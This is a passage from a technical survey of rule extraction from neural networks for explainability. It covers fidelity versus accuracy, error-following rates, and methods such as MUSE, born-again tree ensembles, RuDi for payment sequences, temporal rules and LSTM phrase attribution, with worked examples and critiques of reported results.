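Zhou's *fidelity-accuracy dilemma* arises whenever the teacher gets a case wrong, because copying the teacher lowers the student's accuracy and answering correctly lowers its fidelity. A student with 100% fidelity has the same accuracy as the teacher, even if rules that matched the teacher less closely would have been more accurate. Several researchers had found that extracted rules were more accurate than the network they came from.

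In their 1995 framework, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle asked for both fidelity and accuracy, along with comprehensibility and consistency, which means that rules from different training runs classify test cases alike. Zhou recommends dropping fidelity if the rules are to replace the network, and accuracy if they are to explain it. Bewley agrees and sees no coherent compromise. That seems right as advice on what to optimize, but accuracy is still worth *measuring* when the rules are meant to explain the network, because fidelity and accuracy together show how the rules behave on inputs the network gets wrong.

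With two possible labels, the arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *s* the student's accuracy, and *b* the share of cases that both get wrong. The share that both get right is then *a* + *s* − 1 + *b*. Two wrong answers must be the same answer when there are only two labels, so the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

fidelity = *a* + *s* − 1 + 2*b*.

Since *b* can't be negative, fidelity is at least *a* + *s* − 1. (If that number is negative, the same argument applied to the cases both get right puts the minimum at 1 − *a* − *s*.) And *b* can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, which gives the upper limit:

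|*a* + *s* − 1| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |*a* − *s*|.

If a teacher's accuracy *a* is 95% and a student's accuracy *s* is 94% on a task with two labels, they must agree on between 89% and 99% of cases, even if the student learned from the true labels without using the teacher's outputs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 89.6% of cases, so a fidelity of 90% would be almost no evidence of imitation. With more than two labels, *a* + *s* − 1 is still a lower limit, but the exact formula for fidelity no longer holds because two wrong answers can differ.

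The same formula gives the *error-following rate*, the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats. It equals *b* / (1 − *a*), which works out as

(fidelity − *a* − *s* + 1) / (2(1 − *a*)).

For a two-class task, readers can therefore calculate the share of a model's mistakes that its rules repeat from three percentages that papers commonly publish, provided all three come from the same test cases. In Craven's experiments, TREPAN's trees had similar fidelity on heart disease (96.0%) and protein-coding DNA (94.1%), but the formula implies that they repeated about 91% of the network's mistakes on heart disease and only about 58% on DNA.

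Two students with identical fidelity can be even further apart. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 50 of 1,000 two-class cases:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the teacher's 950 correct answers | 950 | 910 |
| Matches among the teacher's 50 errors | 10 | 50 |
| Fidelity | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 91% |
| Error-following rate | 20% | 100% |

Student A would be an excellent replacement for the teacher but a poor guide to its errors, because it gives the correct answer on 40 of the 50 cases the teacher gets wrong, which are the cases an auditor would most want to find. Student B repeats all 50 errors but adds 40 of its own, so an auditor who trusted it would attribute all 90 to the teacher. Neither student is a safe explanation of the teacher, and the fidelity score doesn't distinguish them.

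A low error-following rate also suggests that the student has mostly learned the task itself, and agrees with the teacher because the teacher has learned it too. Fitting the same kind of rules to the true labels and comparing the results is a good check. Sometimes the results barely differ. The rules of Gao and colleagues repeat 66.2% of 281 teacher errors. When the weights are refit to the true labels, the rules still repeat 63.7% of those errors, and fidelity falls only from 88.8% to 88.7%.

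### Close to the network, worse at the task

A student that agrees with a good model may not have captured what makes the model good. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests whether it has, using linear students instead of rules. Each experiment uses three models: a neural network trained on the data, a linear student trained to imitate the network, and a linear baseline trained directly on the data. Fidelity is the *R*² between the network's predictions and the student's.

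On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the imitator's fidelity was 0.92. Measured against the real costs, the network had an *R*² of 0.87. The baseline, a straight-line formula trained on the data without the network, had an *R*² of 0.78, so the network had learned something useful that such a formula could not express. The imitator scored only 0.67, worse than the baseline.

Even at a fidelity of 0.92, the imitator's predictions typically differ from the network's by 28% of the spread in the network's predictions. If these differences fall where the network improves on a linear model, a small loss of fidelity can remove most of the network's advantage. The imitator also copies the network's errors as far as a linear formula can, while the baseline is not fitted to the network.

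Eshbaugh's other real example concerns house prices in California. Training used only the middle 80% of the income range, and the tests covered that range and the two ends. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and among the highest incomes, but the model to trust was different in each. In the middle, the imitator's error was clearly larger than the network's. Among the highest incomes, it was smaller because the network did badly there.

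Zhou doesn't consider low accuracy an objection to a student whose purpose is to explain. That defense works if the question is what the network does in general, but not if the question is why a company should use the network instead of something simpler, since the student leaves out the part that would answer it. Eshbaugh tested only linear students, and a rule model might catch a sharp threshold that a linear one misses. But the reasoning applies to any student too simple to copy everything, because overall agreement doesn't show which part of the teacher is missing.

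### Rule count, rule length and coverage

Comprehensibility is harder to measure than agreement, so researchers measure the size of the rule set instead. Zhou counts the rules and the conditions in each. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* counts only the rules, which can mislead because a rule can be long. Zhang and colleagues' rules have at most four literals, while the longest from a rival method has 40. Counting the literals in the whole rule set is fairer, though it still treats "more than nine card payments" and an obscure ratio of two averages as equally easy to understand.

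Adding rules usually raises fidelity, so one pair of fidelity and size values is a poor basis for judging a method. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the choice as a *Pareto frontier*, the set of students that cannot be made simpler without losing fidelity or more faithful without adding complexity. In their toy example, a decision tree with seven leaves and a depth of five matches the teacher on 92% of a grid of points. Whether 92% is good depends on how well trees with three or thirty leaves would do. Bonasera and Carrizosa likewise advise against judging an explanation method by one point on this curve. The curve can also show how little complexity is needed for most of the fidelity. Gao and colleagues' rules reach 76.7% fidelity with one variable and 88.8% with 16.

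Poyiadzi and colleagues call a third quantity to trade off *coverage*, meaning the part of the input space that the student is meant to describe. A small student can be very faithful if it has to describe only a small region. To show this, they trained a neural network on two-dimensional data, drew circles of different sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points inside each circle, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's predictions. Agreement generally rose as the circle shrank, but the explanation also changed. The weight on one feature was positive in the largest circle, meaning that higher values favored the positive label, but negative in the smaller circles. Both weights can be correct for their own regions, so a rule given without its region is incomplete and may be the opposite of what is true for the case at hand.

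*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method that makes the regions part of the rules. It produces a *two-level decision set*, in which outer conditions pick out a subgroup and inner rules describe the teacher's predictions within it. For a fraud model, an outer condition might be "the account is less than a month old", followed by a few rules for when the teacher flags such accounts. Users can choose the features that define the subgroups. For example, a doctor who wants to know what a depression model predicts for smokers who don't exercise can ask for smoking and exercise in the outer conditions.

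MUSE chooses its rules from a large pool of candidates by maximizing a weighted sum of five terms. They reward

- few disagreements with the teacher, counted over the cases each rule applies to;
- *cover*, the number of cases to which at least one rule applies;
- little overlap between rules, so that each case gets one reason;
- few conditions in total;
- little repetition of the same features in the outer and inner conditions.

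MUSE also sets hard limits, which in the main experiments were 20 rules, seven conditions in any one part of a rule, and five subgroups. The terms only work together. For instance, an empty rule set would have no disagreements, because no rule would apply to anything, and only the reward for cover prevents the search from choosing it. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that adds, removes and swaps rules and is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible value. This guarantee is weak, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

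The main test used records of about 33,000 people and a five-layer network that predicted depression. MUSE reached roughly 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the competing methods needed at least 20. When size was measured by the number of rules, MUSE did about as well as *interpretable decision sets*, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. Its rules covered 95% to 98% of cases, with overlap between 1% and 2%. Ten conditions per rule is still a lot to read, and at 80% fidelity the rules disagree with the network on about one patient in five.

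Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They divided 33 participants among three types of explanation and asked each person five questions about what the model would do with particular patients.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |
| Interpretable decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
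| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
| MUSE, with subgroups chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78.3 seconds |

The last row comes from a separate group of 11 people. The groups were small, but the differences in time are large, and decision lists took the longest to read. The researchers marked answers against the explanation, not the network, so someone could score 100% by correctly reading a rule that was wrong about the network. The study therefore shows that subgroup rules are easier to read, but not whether readers end up with true beliefs about the network.

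Coverage can also be partial by design. Vidal and Ferry describe *hybrid* models, in which readable rules decide the cases they handle well and an opaque model decides the rest. Designers trade the share of cases decided by rules, called the model's "transparency", against accuracy. The rules need no fidelity score on these cases because they make the decisions themselves. They don't explain the opaque model's decisions on the remaining cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

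### Exact copies and what they cost

An investigator doesn't need to measure fidelity if the student is guaranteed to match the teacher, which is possible when the teacher is a group of voting decision trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns such a group into a single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. The method works because each tree in the group compares features with thresholds, and together the thresholds cut the input space into boxes. Inside a box, no tree's answer changes, so the vote doesn't change either, and a student that matches the vote in every box matches the teacher everywhere.

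To find the shallowest such tree, the algorithm checks whether all the boxes in a block have the same answer. If they do, one leaf is enough. Otherwise, it tries the thresholds that could split the block in two, solves each half in the same way, and keeps the split whose deeper half is shallowest. It stores every solution because the same block comes up many times, and it skips splits that can't improve on the best one so far. The difficulty is the number of boxes. Eight features with five thresholds each already make 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree is an exact copy is NP-hard.

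They tried the method on six datasets, with forests of ten trees that had at most eight leaves each.

| Model | Average number of leaves | Exact copy of the forest? |
|---|---|---|
| Original forest, all ten trees together | 51 | – |
| Shallowest exact tree | 567 | yes |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227 | yes |
| Shallowest exact tree after pruning | 33 | not guaranteed |

On average, finding the shallowest tree took seven seconds and finding the tree with the fewest leaves took about four minutes, though the latter took 23 minutes on one dataset. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees an exact match, but not the smallest tree. It took less than a second on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

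The exact trees are much larger than the forests they copy, and on one dataset the shallowest had more than 2,000 leaves. Much of their size comes from covering inputs that don't occur. For example, a forest makes a prediction for a patient who is both male and pregnant, because some combination of its thresholds covers that case, and an exact copy must reproduce that prediction. TREPAN's invented inputs cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

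Pruning deals with this by removing every split that has no training example on one of its sides. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training data, since none of those examples went down the missing branches, but it may differ elsewhere. Vidal and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. They don't report how often the pruned tree and the forest agree on test cases, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement. On the two-class breast cancer data, where the forest scored 95.3% and the pruned tree 94.6%, the bounds allow any agreement from 89.9% to 99.3%. The true figure is probably near the top, because the pruned tree keeps the parts of the exact copy that training examples reached.

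Vidal and Ferry suggest a compromise: demand an exact match only on plausible inputs. Existing algorithms for shrinking ensembles do something similar. They search for an input on which the small and large ensembles disagree, add it as a constraint, and repeat until none remains. Recent versions search only a region that contains a chosen share of the real data, or only the inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. This guarantees that the two ensembles agree on a stated set of inputs, which is more useful than a percentage measured on a sample or an exact but unreadable copy.

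Vidal and colleagues say that a neural network usually can't be copied exactly, because its decision boundaries don't follow a grid of thresholds. Researchers who explain sequence models therefore nearly always have to estimate fidelity as a percentage on a sample.

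## Rules over statistics of behaviour sequences

A rule learner needs fixed columns, which a list of payments doesn't have. RuDi, a method by Zhang and colleagues, builds them automatically. Its first stage searches for *statistics*, numbers computed from a whole sequence, that track the teacher's scores. Its second stage combines conditions on those statistics into weighted rules that rank users as the teacher does.

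### Building a statistic

RuDi treats a user's history as a table with one row per event and builds statistics by chaining operators. Some operators filter the rows, select a column or group rows that share a value. Others aggregate a column into one number, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. A chain has at most four operators by default.

Take an account with five payments:

| Payment | Card | Industry | Money |
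|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | debit | household | 40 |
| 2 | credit | virtual | 120 |
| 3 | debit | travel | 300 |
| 4 | credit | virtual | 80 |
| 5 | credit | household | 25 |

The total paid by credit card is Sum ∘ Select(money) ∘ Filter(card = credit), read from right to left. The filter keeps the credit card rows, which are payments 2, 4 and 5. Select(money) takes their amounts, 120, 80 and 25, and Sum adds them to get 225. Selecting a category instead of an amount gives a column of ones and zeros, so Sum ∘ Select(card = credit) counts the credit card payments, of which there are 3.

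The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. RuDi therefore uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique familiar from game-playing programs that spends most of its trials on the options that have done well so far. The root of the tree is an empty chain, and each branch adds an operator. One trial goes like this:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest selection score (given below), until reaching a complete chain or a node with an untried operator.
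2. Add one untried operator.
3. Complete the chain with random operators and compute the resulting statistic for 128 randomly chosen users. The reward is the absolute correlation between the statistic and the teacher's scores for those users.
4. Credit the reward to the new node and to every node above it.

The selection score of a child *v*′ of node *v* is

Q(*v*′)/C(*v*′) + *c* √(2 ln C(*v*) / C(*v*′)).

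C is the number of visits to a node and Q is the sum of its rewards, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is large for children that the search has rarely visited. Zhang and colleagues set *c* to 1/√2, which reduces the second term to √(ln C(*v*) / C(*v*′)). Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. One child has an average reward of 0.5 over 60 visits and scores 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78. Another has an average reward of 0.4 over five visits and scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the search tries it next.

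After 500 trials, RuDi picks the operator with the best average reward as the first in the chain. It then runs a new search for the next operator, and repeats this until the chain is complete. Finding 20 statistics this way takes at most about 5.1 million evaluations of a chain on one user's history, however many users the dataset has. Each reward is noisy, since a correlation measured on 128 users can easily be off by 0.1, but the search averages many rewards.

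Some chains produce several columns, one for each category. The reward is then the correlation between the teacher's scores and the best linear combination of those columns.

### Avoiding twenty versions of one number

Running this search 20 times would probably return the sum, the mean and the median of the same payments. RuDi forbids exact repeats, and it also changes the target after each success. Once it has *k* statistics *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, it fits a linear regression that predicts the teacher's scores *y* from them and keeps only what the regression misses:

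*ŷ* = *y* − (β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + … + βₖ*X*ₖ).

The next search uses the correlation with *ŷ* as its reward. Least-squares regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every statistic already in the regression, so a near copy of one of them receives almost no reward.

The new reward, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a partial correlation, is strictly a *semipartial* one, because the regression removes the old statistics' contribution from the teacher's scores but not from the new statistic. As a result, RuDi's search favours statistics that add new kinds of information over refinements of the old ones. For example, if the old statistics already explain 91% of the variance in a candidate, its reward is only √0.09, or 30%, of its partial correlation.

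The reward also captures only linear relationships, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the teacher gives high scores to accounts with very few payments and to accounts with very many. The number of payments might then have no linear correlation with the score, so the search would skip it, even though two thresholds on it would make good rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the correlation with a test for other kinds of dependence, which would fix this but require more computation.

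### From statistics to weighted rules

The second stage needs true-or-false literals, so RuDi compares each numerical statistic with 11 thresholds, its 0th, 10th, 20th, ..., 100th percentiles among the users. A typical literal is "the total paid is above the 70th percentile". Twenty such statistics give 220 literals. RuDi adds the negation of each, plus a constant "true" and a constant "false", for 442 inputs.

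These thresholds are coarse for rare behavior. If 85% of users never buy travel, every percentile from the 0th to the 80th is zero, so nine of the 11 literals mean "at least one travel purchase". No training user exceeds the 100th percentile, so the highest useful threshold is the 90th. A rule can pick out the top tenth of users on some statistic but not the top hundredth, which is a drawback in fraud detection.

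The student is a small network of logical units. Each unit takes two inputs, and half the units compute AND while the rest compute OR. With 1 for true and 0 for false, *a* AND *b* is *ab*, and *a* OR *b* is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The default network has two layers, so a rule can contain at most four literals. The constants allow shorter rules, since "*a* AND true" is just *a*.

Which two inputs should a unit take? The choice is all-or-nothing, and gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, needs quantities it can adjust a little at a time. RuDi uses the *Gumbel-softmax* method, which replaces the choice with a mixture that gradually hardens. For each of its two slots, a unit has a learned preference *w* for every candidate input. The method adds random noise *g*, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and computes the mixing weights

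*q* = softmax((*w* + *g*)/τ).

Softmax with temperature τ turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If three candidates have noisy preferences of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero. Training lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.0001. By then, each slot effectively holds one input, and the network is a set of ordinary logical rules.

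A user's score ỹ is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. To train the weights and the preferences together, RuDi compares pairs of users. The paper prints the loss, the quantity that training is supposed to make small, as

L = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ [ 𝟙(*y*ᵢ > *y*ⱼ) ln σ(ỹᵢ − ỹⱼ) + 𝟙(*y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ) ln σ(ỹⱼ − ỹᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different users, 𝟙 is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This formula lacks a minus sign. Suppose the teacher scores user *i* above user *j*. If the student agrees by a margin of 2, the pair contributes ln σ(2), or −0.13. If the student has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the pair contributes −2.13, which is smaller. Minimizing the printed formula would therefore train the student to reverse the teacher's ranking. Zhang and colleagues can't have done that, because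 their students' ranking fidelity is far above 0.5, so this is presumably a misprint. With a minus sign in front, the formula is a standard ranking loss.

### The fraud rules

Zhang and colleagues applied RuDi to data from Tencent's mobile payment service, with 34.7 million transactions by 222,306 users. Fewer than 4.56% of the users carry a fraud label. They published four of the resulting rules:

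| Weight | Rule |
|---|---|
| −0.37 | more than 14 debit card payments, or more than 44,916 paid in total |
| −0.30 | more than 9 credit card payments |
| +0.52 | more than 9 purchases of virtual products, and no more than 17 of household products |
| +0.46 | no more than 4,457.3 paid in total, and no travel purchases |

If an account has bought 12 virtual products and nothing else, for a total of 3,000, with ten payments by credit card and two by debit card, the last three rules apply and together add 0.67 to its score. With nine credit card payments and three debit card payments, it would get 0.97. A support agent could follow that arithmetic and explain it to a customer, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted.

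This case is weak evidence about explaining sequence models, though. The teacher was an ensemble that used features designed by senior business analysts, so its inputs may have been counts and totals much like the ones in the rules. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the rules' fidelity to the teacher. They judge the rules a success because the rules fit what people in the industry expect.

### How well the rules follow their teachers

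The measured results come from three public datasets. The Wikipedia dataset contains the edits of 33,576 users. Administrators had blocked about half of them for vandalism. Elo contains the card transactions of about 202,000 customers, with labels for loyalty. RedHat contains the activities of about 145,000 people, with labels for potential business value. Histories average 23 events in the Wikipedia dataset, 95 in Elo and 13 in RedHat.

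Each dataset had two teachers. The first was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but simpler, which processed the events forwards and backwards. The second was LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. LightGBM can't take sequences as input, so Zhang and colleagues first used their aggregation operators to turn each history into a table.

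The table gives the ranking fidelity of RuDi's rules next to the AUC of both models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive user scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher's AUC | Rules' AUC | Rules' fidelity | Best rival's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Wikipedia | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.921 | 0.887 |
| GRU | Elo | 0.635 | 0.581 | 0.763 | 0.736 |
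| GRU | RedHat | 0.638 | 0.610 | 0.801 | 0.762 |
| LightGBM | Wikipedia | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.916 | 0.887 |
| LightGBM | Elo | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| LightGBM | RedHat | 0.690 | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.700 |

The baselines were CART, two versions of Lasso (a linear model that drops most of its inputs) and RRL, an earlier logical network. All of them received the statistics that RuDi's first stage found, so the last column tests only the second stage. RRL's longest rule had 40 literals because RRL lets a unit take any number of inputs. RuDi's rules were much shorter but still matched the teacher better every time.

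A separate test of the first stage measured the correlation, on training data, between the GRU's scores and the best linear combination of each method's statistics. RuDi's statistics reached 0.94 on Wikipedia, 0.73 on Elo and 0.79 on RedHat, against 0.70, 0.42 and 0.59 for random chains. The best of the other methods reached 0.93 on Wikipedia but only 0.66 on RedHat. Squaring the Elo figure shows that a linear model over RuDi's statistics misses almost half of the variance in the GRU's scores. Rules can express some relationships that a linear model can't, but that is a lot of variance for 20 short rules to recover.

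On Elo, the rules kept 60% of the GRU's advantage over guessing and 98% of LightGBM's. On RedHat, they kept 79% of the GRU's advantage and 63% of LightGBM's. On both datasets, the rules followed the more accurate teacher (the GRU on Elo, LightGBM on RedHat) less closely, perhaps because it had learned something more complicated. The GRU's use of transaction order, which LightGBM wasn't given and the rules mostly can't express, could explain the Elo result but not the RedHat one.

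Longer chains of operators improved the statistics on Elo. On the other two datasets, the search selected short chains even when longer ones were available. More rules also helped, but extra layers of logical units made little difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding statistics and rules but keeping each rule short, though twenty rules of up to four literals are already a fair amount to read.

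### Testing the claim about mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues claim that their rules reveal the teacher's underlying mechanisms. Their experiments measured how well statistics correlate with the teacher's scores, how often the rules put two users in the same order as the teacher, and how well the rules predict the true labels. All three concern outputs. None of the experiments looked at the GRU's hidden state or changed an input to see how its score responded. (The general problem of inferring mechanisms from outputs has its own section later.)

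Shuffling an account's events doesn't change the score given by rules like the Tencent ones, because every statistic in them is a sum or a mean. An investigator could therefore test whether such rules suit the GRU by shuffling the histories of a few thousand test users and running the GRU on both versions. If its scores hardly changed, order would play little part in its computation, and rules over counts could at least be the right kind of description. If they changed a lot, the GRU would be using information about order that no such rule contains, however high the rules' fidelity. The test would take little work, since Zhang and colleagues have released their code and trained teachers.

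Distillation between neural networks has a similar problem. In *Learning to Reason*, Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026) argue that the usual methods for time series mainly pass on the teacher's predictive accuracy. Their own method also trains the student on how important each time step is to the teacher's prediction, to encourage it to rely on the same parts of the input. Their student is another neural network, but a rule learner could use the same target, for instance by penalizing rules over events that have little effect on the teacher's prediction.

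### What counting does to order

The security model flags a sequence when a g (gift card) comes immediately after a p (password change). The obvious rule based on counts is "at least one p and at least one g". Among the 27 three-event strings, this rule flags all six that the teacher flags, but also six that the teacher clears: p o g, g p o, g o p, o g p, g p p and g g p.

| Student | Strings on which it matches the teacher | Agreement |
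|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 21 | 77.8% |
| At least one p and at least one g | 21 | 77.8% |
| Best possible using counts | 23 | 85.2% |
| Best possible using counts and the first event | 24 | 88.9% |
| Some g has p as its previous event | 27 | 100% |

The obvious rule is no better than a student that never flags anything. The best rule over counts adds the condition "and no o", which helps only because the strings are just three events long. This condition would be a strange way to explain the model to an auditor, because the model's output doesn't depend on whether an account contains other events.

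The problem is worse for longer histories. In a history of 50 events, one p and one g can occupy 2,450 different pairs of positions. The teacher flags 49 of these, but a student that uses only counts has to give the same output for all 2,450.

Besides counting, RuDi's operators can take the first item, sort the rows by a numerical column and keep the top five. The first item gives some information about order, but the table shows that it resolves only one more string. Sorting is of limited use because, after a sort by amount, the first item is an extreme payment, regardless of when it happened. Sorting also requires a numerical column, which the Wikipedia and RedHat data don't have. None of these operators can directly check whether one event comes right after another.

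Adding a column that holds each event's predecessor would fix this example. The chain Sum ∘ Select(previous = p) ∘ Filter(event = g) would then count the g's that immediately follow a p. "More than zero" would be the exact rule, and the search could find it with three operators. But the investigator has to suspect that neighboring events matter, and would need another column for a teacher whose output depends on whether a p occurred within the last ten events.

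### Rules with delays

More recent work on event sequences includes time in the rules. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) presents RULES, a network that predicts the next event from which events happened earlier and how long ago. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who bought a computer case 1–43 days ago and a processor 2–21 days ago will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next. Like RuDi, RULES starts with soft choices and lowers a temperature until they become logical conditions. The first layer learns the events and the limits of each delay, the second combines these conditions with AND, and each rule that applies adds to the scores of the possible next events.

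RULES learns from recorded events, without a teacher model. One could instead train it on a transformer's predictions, since the loss only needs a target event for each position. Its accuracy suggests how well this might work. The last column gives results for RUNES, which adds a transformer to correct the finished rules.

| Dataset | Number of rules | Accuracy of RULES | Accuracy of a transformer | Accuracy of RUNES |
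|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 26 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Chorales | 33 | 21.0% | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Commits | 51 | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| Rolling Mill | 77 | 34.1% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Amazon | 42 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The Rolling Mill rules are 37 points less accurate than the transformer, so they can match it on at most 63% of predictions, though rules trained on the transformer's own outputs might do better. RUNES recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it does so with an opaque component. Excluding Commits, where the correction didn't help, at least one rule applied to 64% of test predictions on average, but to only 17% on Amazon.

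Bauerschmidt and colleagues also planted 20 rules in synthetic sequences and checked whether RULES found them, a test that would suit RuDi. The rules that RULES found corresponded well to planted ones, but it missed some and often replaced a long condition with a shorter one. It correctly found no rules in purely random sequences. A harder test would be to plant a known pattern in a GRU's training data and then distill the GRU, because the GRU might not have learned the pattern.

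Delays only partly solve the security example. The rule "p two steps ago and g one step ago" finds a pair at the end of the history. Each delay counts back from the moment of prediction, not from one event to the other, so a pair one step earlier needs its own rule. An account with 50 events needs 49 rules, as it did with fixed positions. Widening both delays to cover the whole history turns the rule back into "at least one p and at least one g".

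*Temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, can express in one line the condition that at some point there was a g and at the step before it there was a p. Bauerschmidt and colleagues note that the conditions in RULES belong to a restricted part of such a logic. This part does not allow one statement about time inside another. They also cite an earlier network that learns temporal-logic formulas for classifying sequences, but the computation needed to extract its formulas grows exponentially with the number of event types, so extraction would be manageable with three types but impractical with two hundred.

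For numerical signals, *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) describes a classifier that bases its predictions on formulas in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the pressure stays above 5 for ten seconds". Because the formulas are part of the classifier, they explain that classifier, not an existing opaque model. *Interpretable Hybrid-Rule Temporal Point Processes* (2025) reviews a related group of models that use logic rules to model event sequences in continuous time. According to Bauerschmidt and colleagues, interpretable models of this type mainly explain when events happen, not which event comes next.

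*Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) predicts how a process such as a purchase approval will continue, and uses a student model to explain the predictions. A program similar to LightGBM predicts the decisions, and the student, a decision tree trained to imitate it, supplies the reasons. In two of the four event logs, most of the test decisions received a full justification from the rules, but in the other two, most received none. The paper attributes this to the tree being an imperfect copy and to the rules testing attributes of future events, such as an amount, that are themselves predictions. A rule that requires several conditions to hold fails if a single attribute is wrong. If each of four attributes were right 90% of the time, independently, all four would be right only 66% of the time.

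### Rules for continuous signals

A heartbeat recording or an engine's noise is a list of numbers with no ready-made events, so a method must first find them. *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives* (2024) extracts four kinds: rising stretches, falling stretches, peaks and troughs. It describes each rise or fall by its start time, duration and average slope, and each peak or trough by its time and height. It then clusters similar events and counts how many events from each cluster a signal contains. Finally, it trains a decision tree to predict the teacher's outputs from these counts.

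These counts keep more information about order than RuDi's sums, because time is one of the properties that define a cluster. For example, "at least one event from cluster 3" might mean a high peak near the end of the recording. But the tree still can't test whether one event follows another unless the two usually occur at different times.

With two kinds of neural network as teachers, average fidelity ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 on four datasets. The trees averaged 10 to 12 nodes on the two small datasets and around 40 on the two large ones. The results for the small datasets are weak evidence because fidelity was measured on only 15 signals in each. Each dataset has 200 signals, a quarter of which were test cases for the teacher, and the tree trained on 70% of those 50. The figures for GunPoint, a small dataset of hand movements, are also inconsistent. A teacher with 99% accuracy and a tree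 with 74% can agree on at most 75% of two-class cases, yet the reported fidelity is 88%. The three percentages must come from different cases or different definitions.

In *L2GTX*, the same group (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) moves away from a single tree, which they argue gives no control over how well individual predictions are explained. L2GTX first explains a sample of predictions one at a time, as LIME would, but it alters segments of the signal and fits the linear model to event counts. It then merges similar events across the sample, picks representative signals that cover the most important ones, and summarizes the events for each class. A summary might include a high peak at a typical time, with the usual variation around it.

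Mekonnen and colleagues report a "global faithfulness" of 0.50 to 0.83 that stays stable however aggressively the method merges events. This measure is the average *R*² of the linear models for the selected signals. The method fits these models before merging events, so merging can affect the measure only by changing which signals are selected. The merged summary could therefore be badly wrong about the teacher with little effect on the score. Unlike a tree, the summary makes no predictions that could be checked against the teacher's on new signals.

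Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, produce rules that someone can check. They start from the importance scores that LIME or SHAP assigns to each time step. For the most important steps, they look for ranges within which the values can vary without changing the teacher's prediction. This gives rules such as "if the signal is between 0.2 and 0.6 at step 40, the class is A", each with its coverage and confidence. When several explanation methods give different rules for the same signal, they combine them into one. However, the rules refer to fixed time steps, so a rule can fail when a heartbeat arrives slightly late, even if the heartbeat's shape is unchanged. The condition "event 2 is p" had the same problem with accounts of different lengths.

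## Rules over word patterns in text

RuDi's conditions mostly can't express that one event follows another. In text, the simplest condition that captures word order is a phrase, such as "the review contains *not worth the money*". A large collection of texts has too many phrases to test every one, so researchers have used the teacher to pick promising ones.

### Phrases that move an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, did this for the LSTM, whose memory is a list of numbers called the cell state. Write *c*ⱼ for the cell state after word *j*, and *c*ₙ for the state after the last word. For each class *i*, such as "positive", the network computes the score

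exp(*W*ᵢ · [*o* ⊙ tanh(*c*ₙ)]).

*W*ᵢ is a list of learned weights, *o* is a gate that sets how much each number in the cell state counts at the end, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The class with the highest score wins. Murdoch and Szlam split this score into one factor per word:

βᵢⱼ = exp(*W*ᵢ · [*o* ⊙ (tanh(*c*ⱼ) − tanh(*c*ⱼ₋₁))]).

Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate states and gives the full score. A word raised the score for that class if its factor is above 1 and lowered it if its factor is below 1.

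For example, an LSTM might have a single number as its cell state, a gate of 1, and weights of 2 for "negative" and −2 for "positive". As it reads "not worth it", tanh(*c*) goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5, and stays there. The words' factors for "negative" are 1.49, 1.82 and 1, which multiply to 2.72. Their factors for "positive" are 0.67, 0.55 and 1, which multiply to 0.37.

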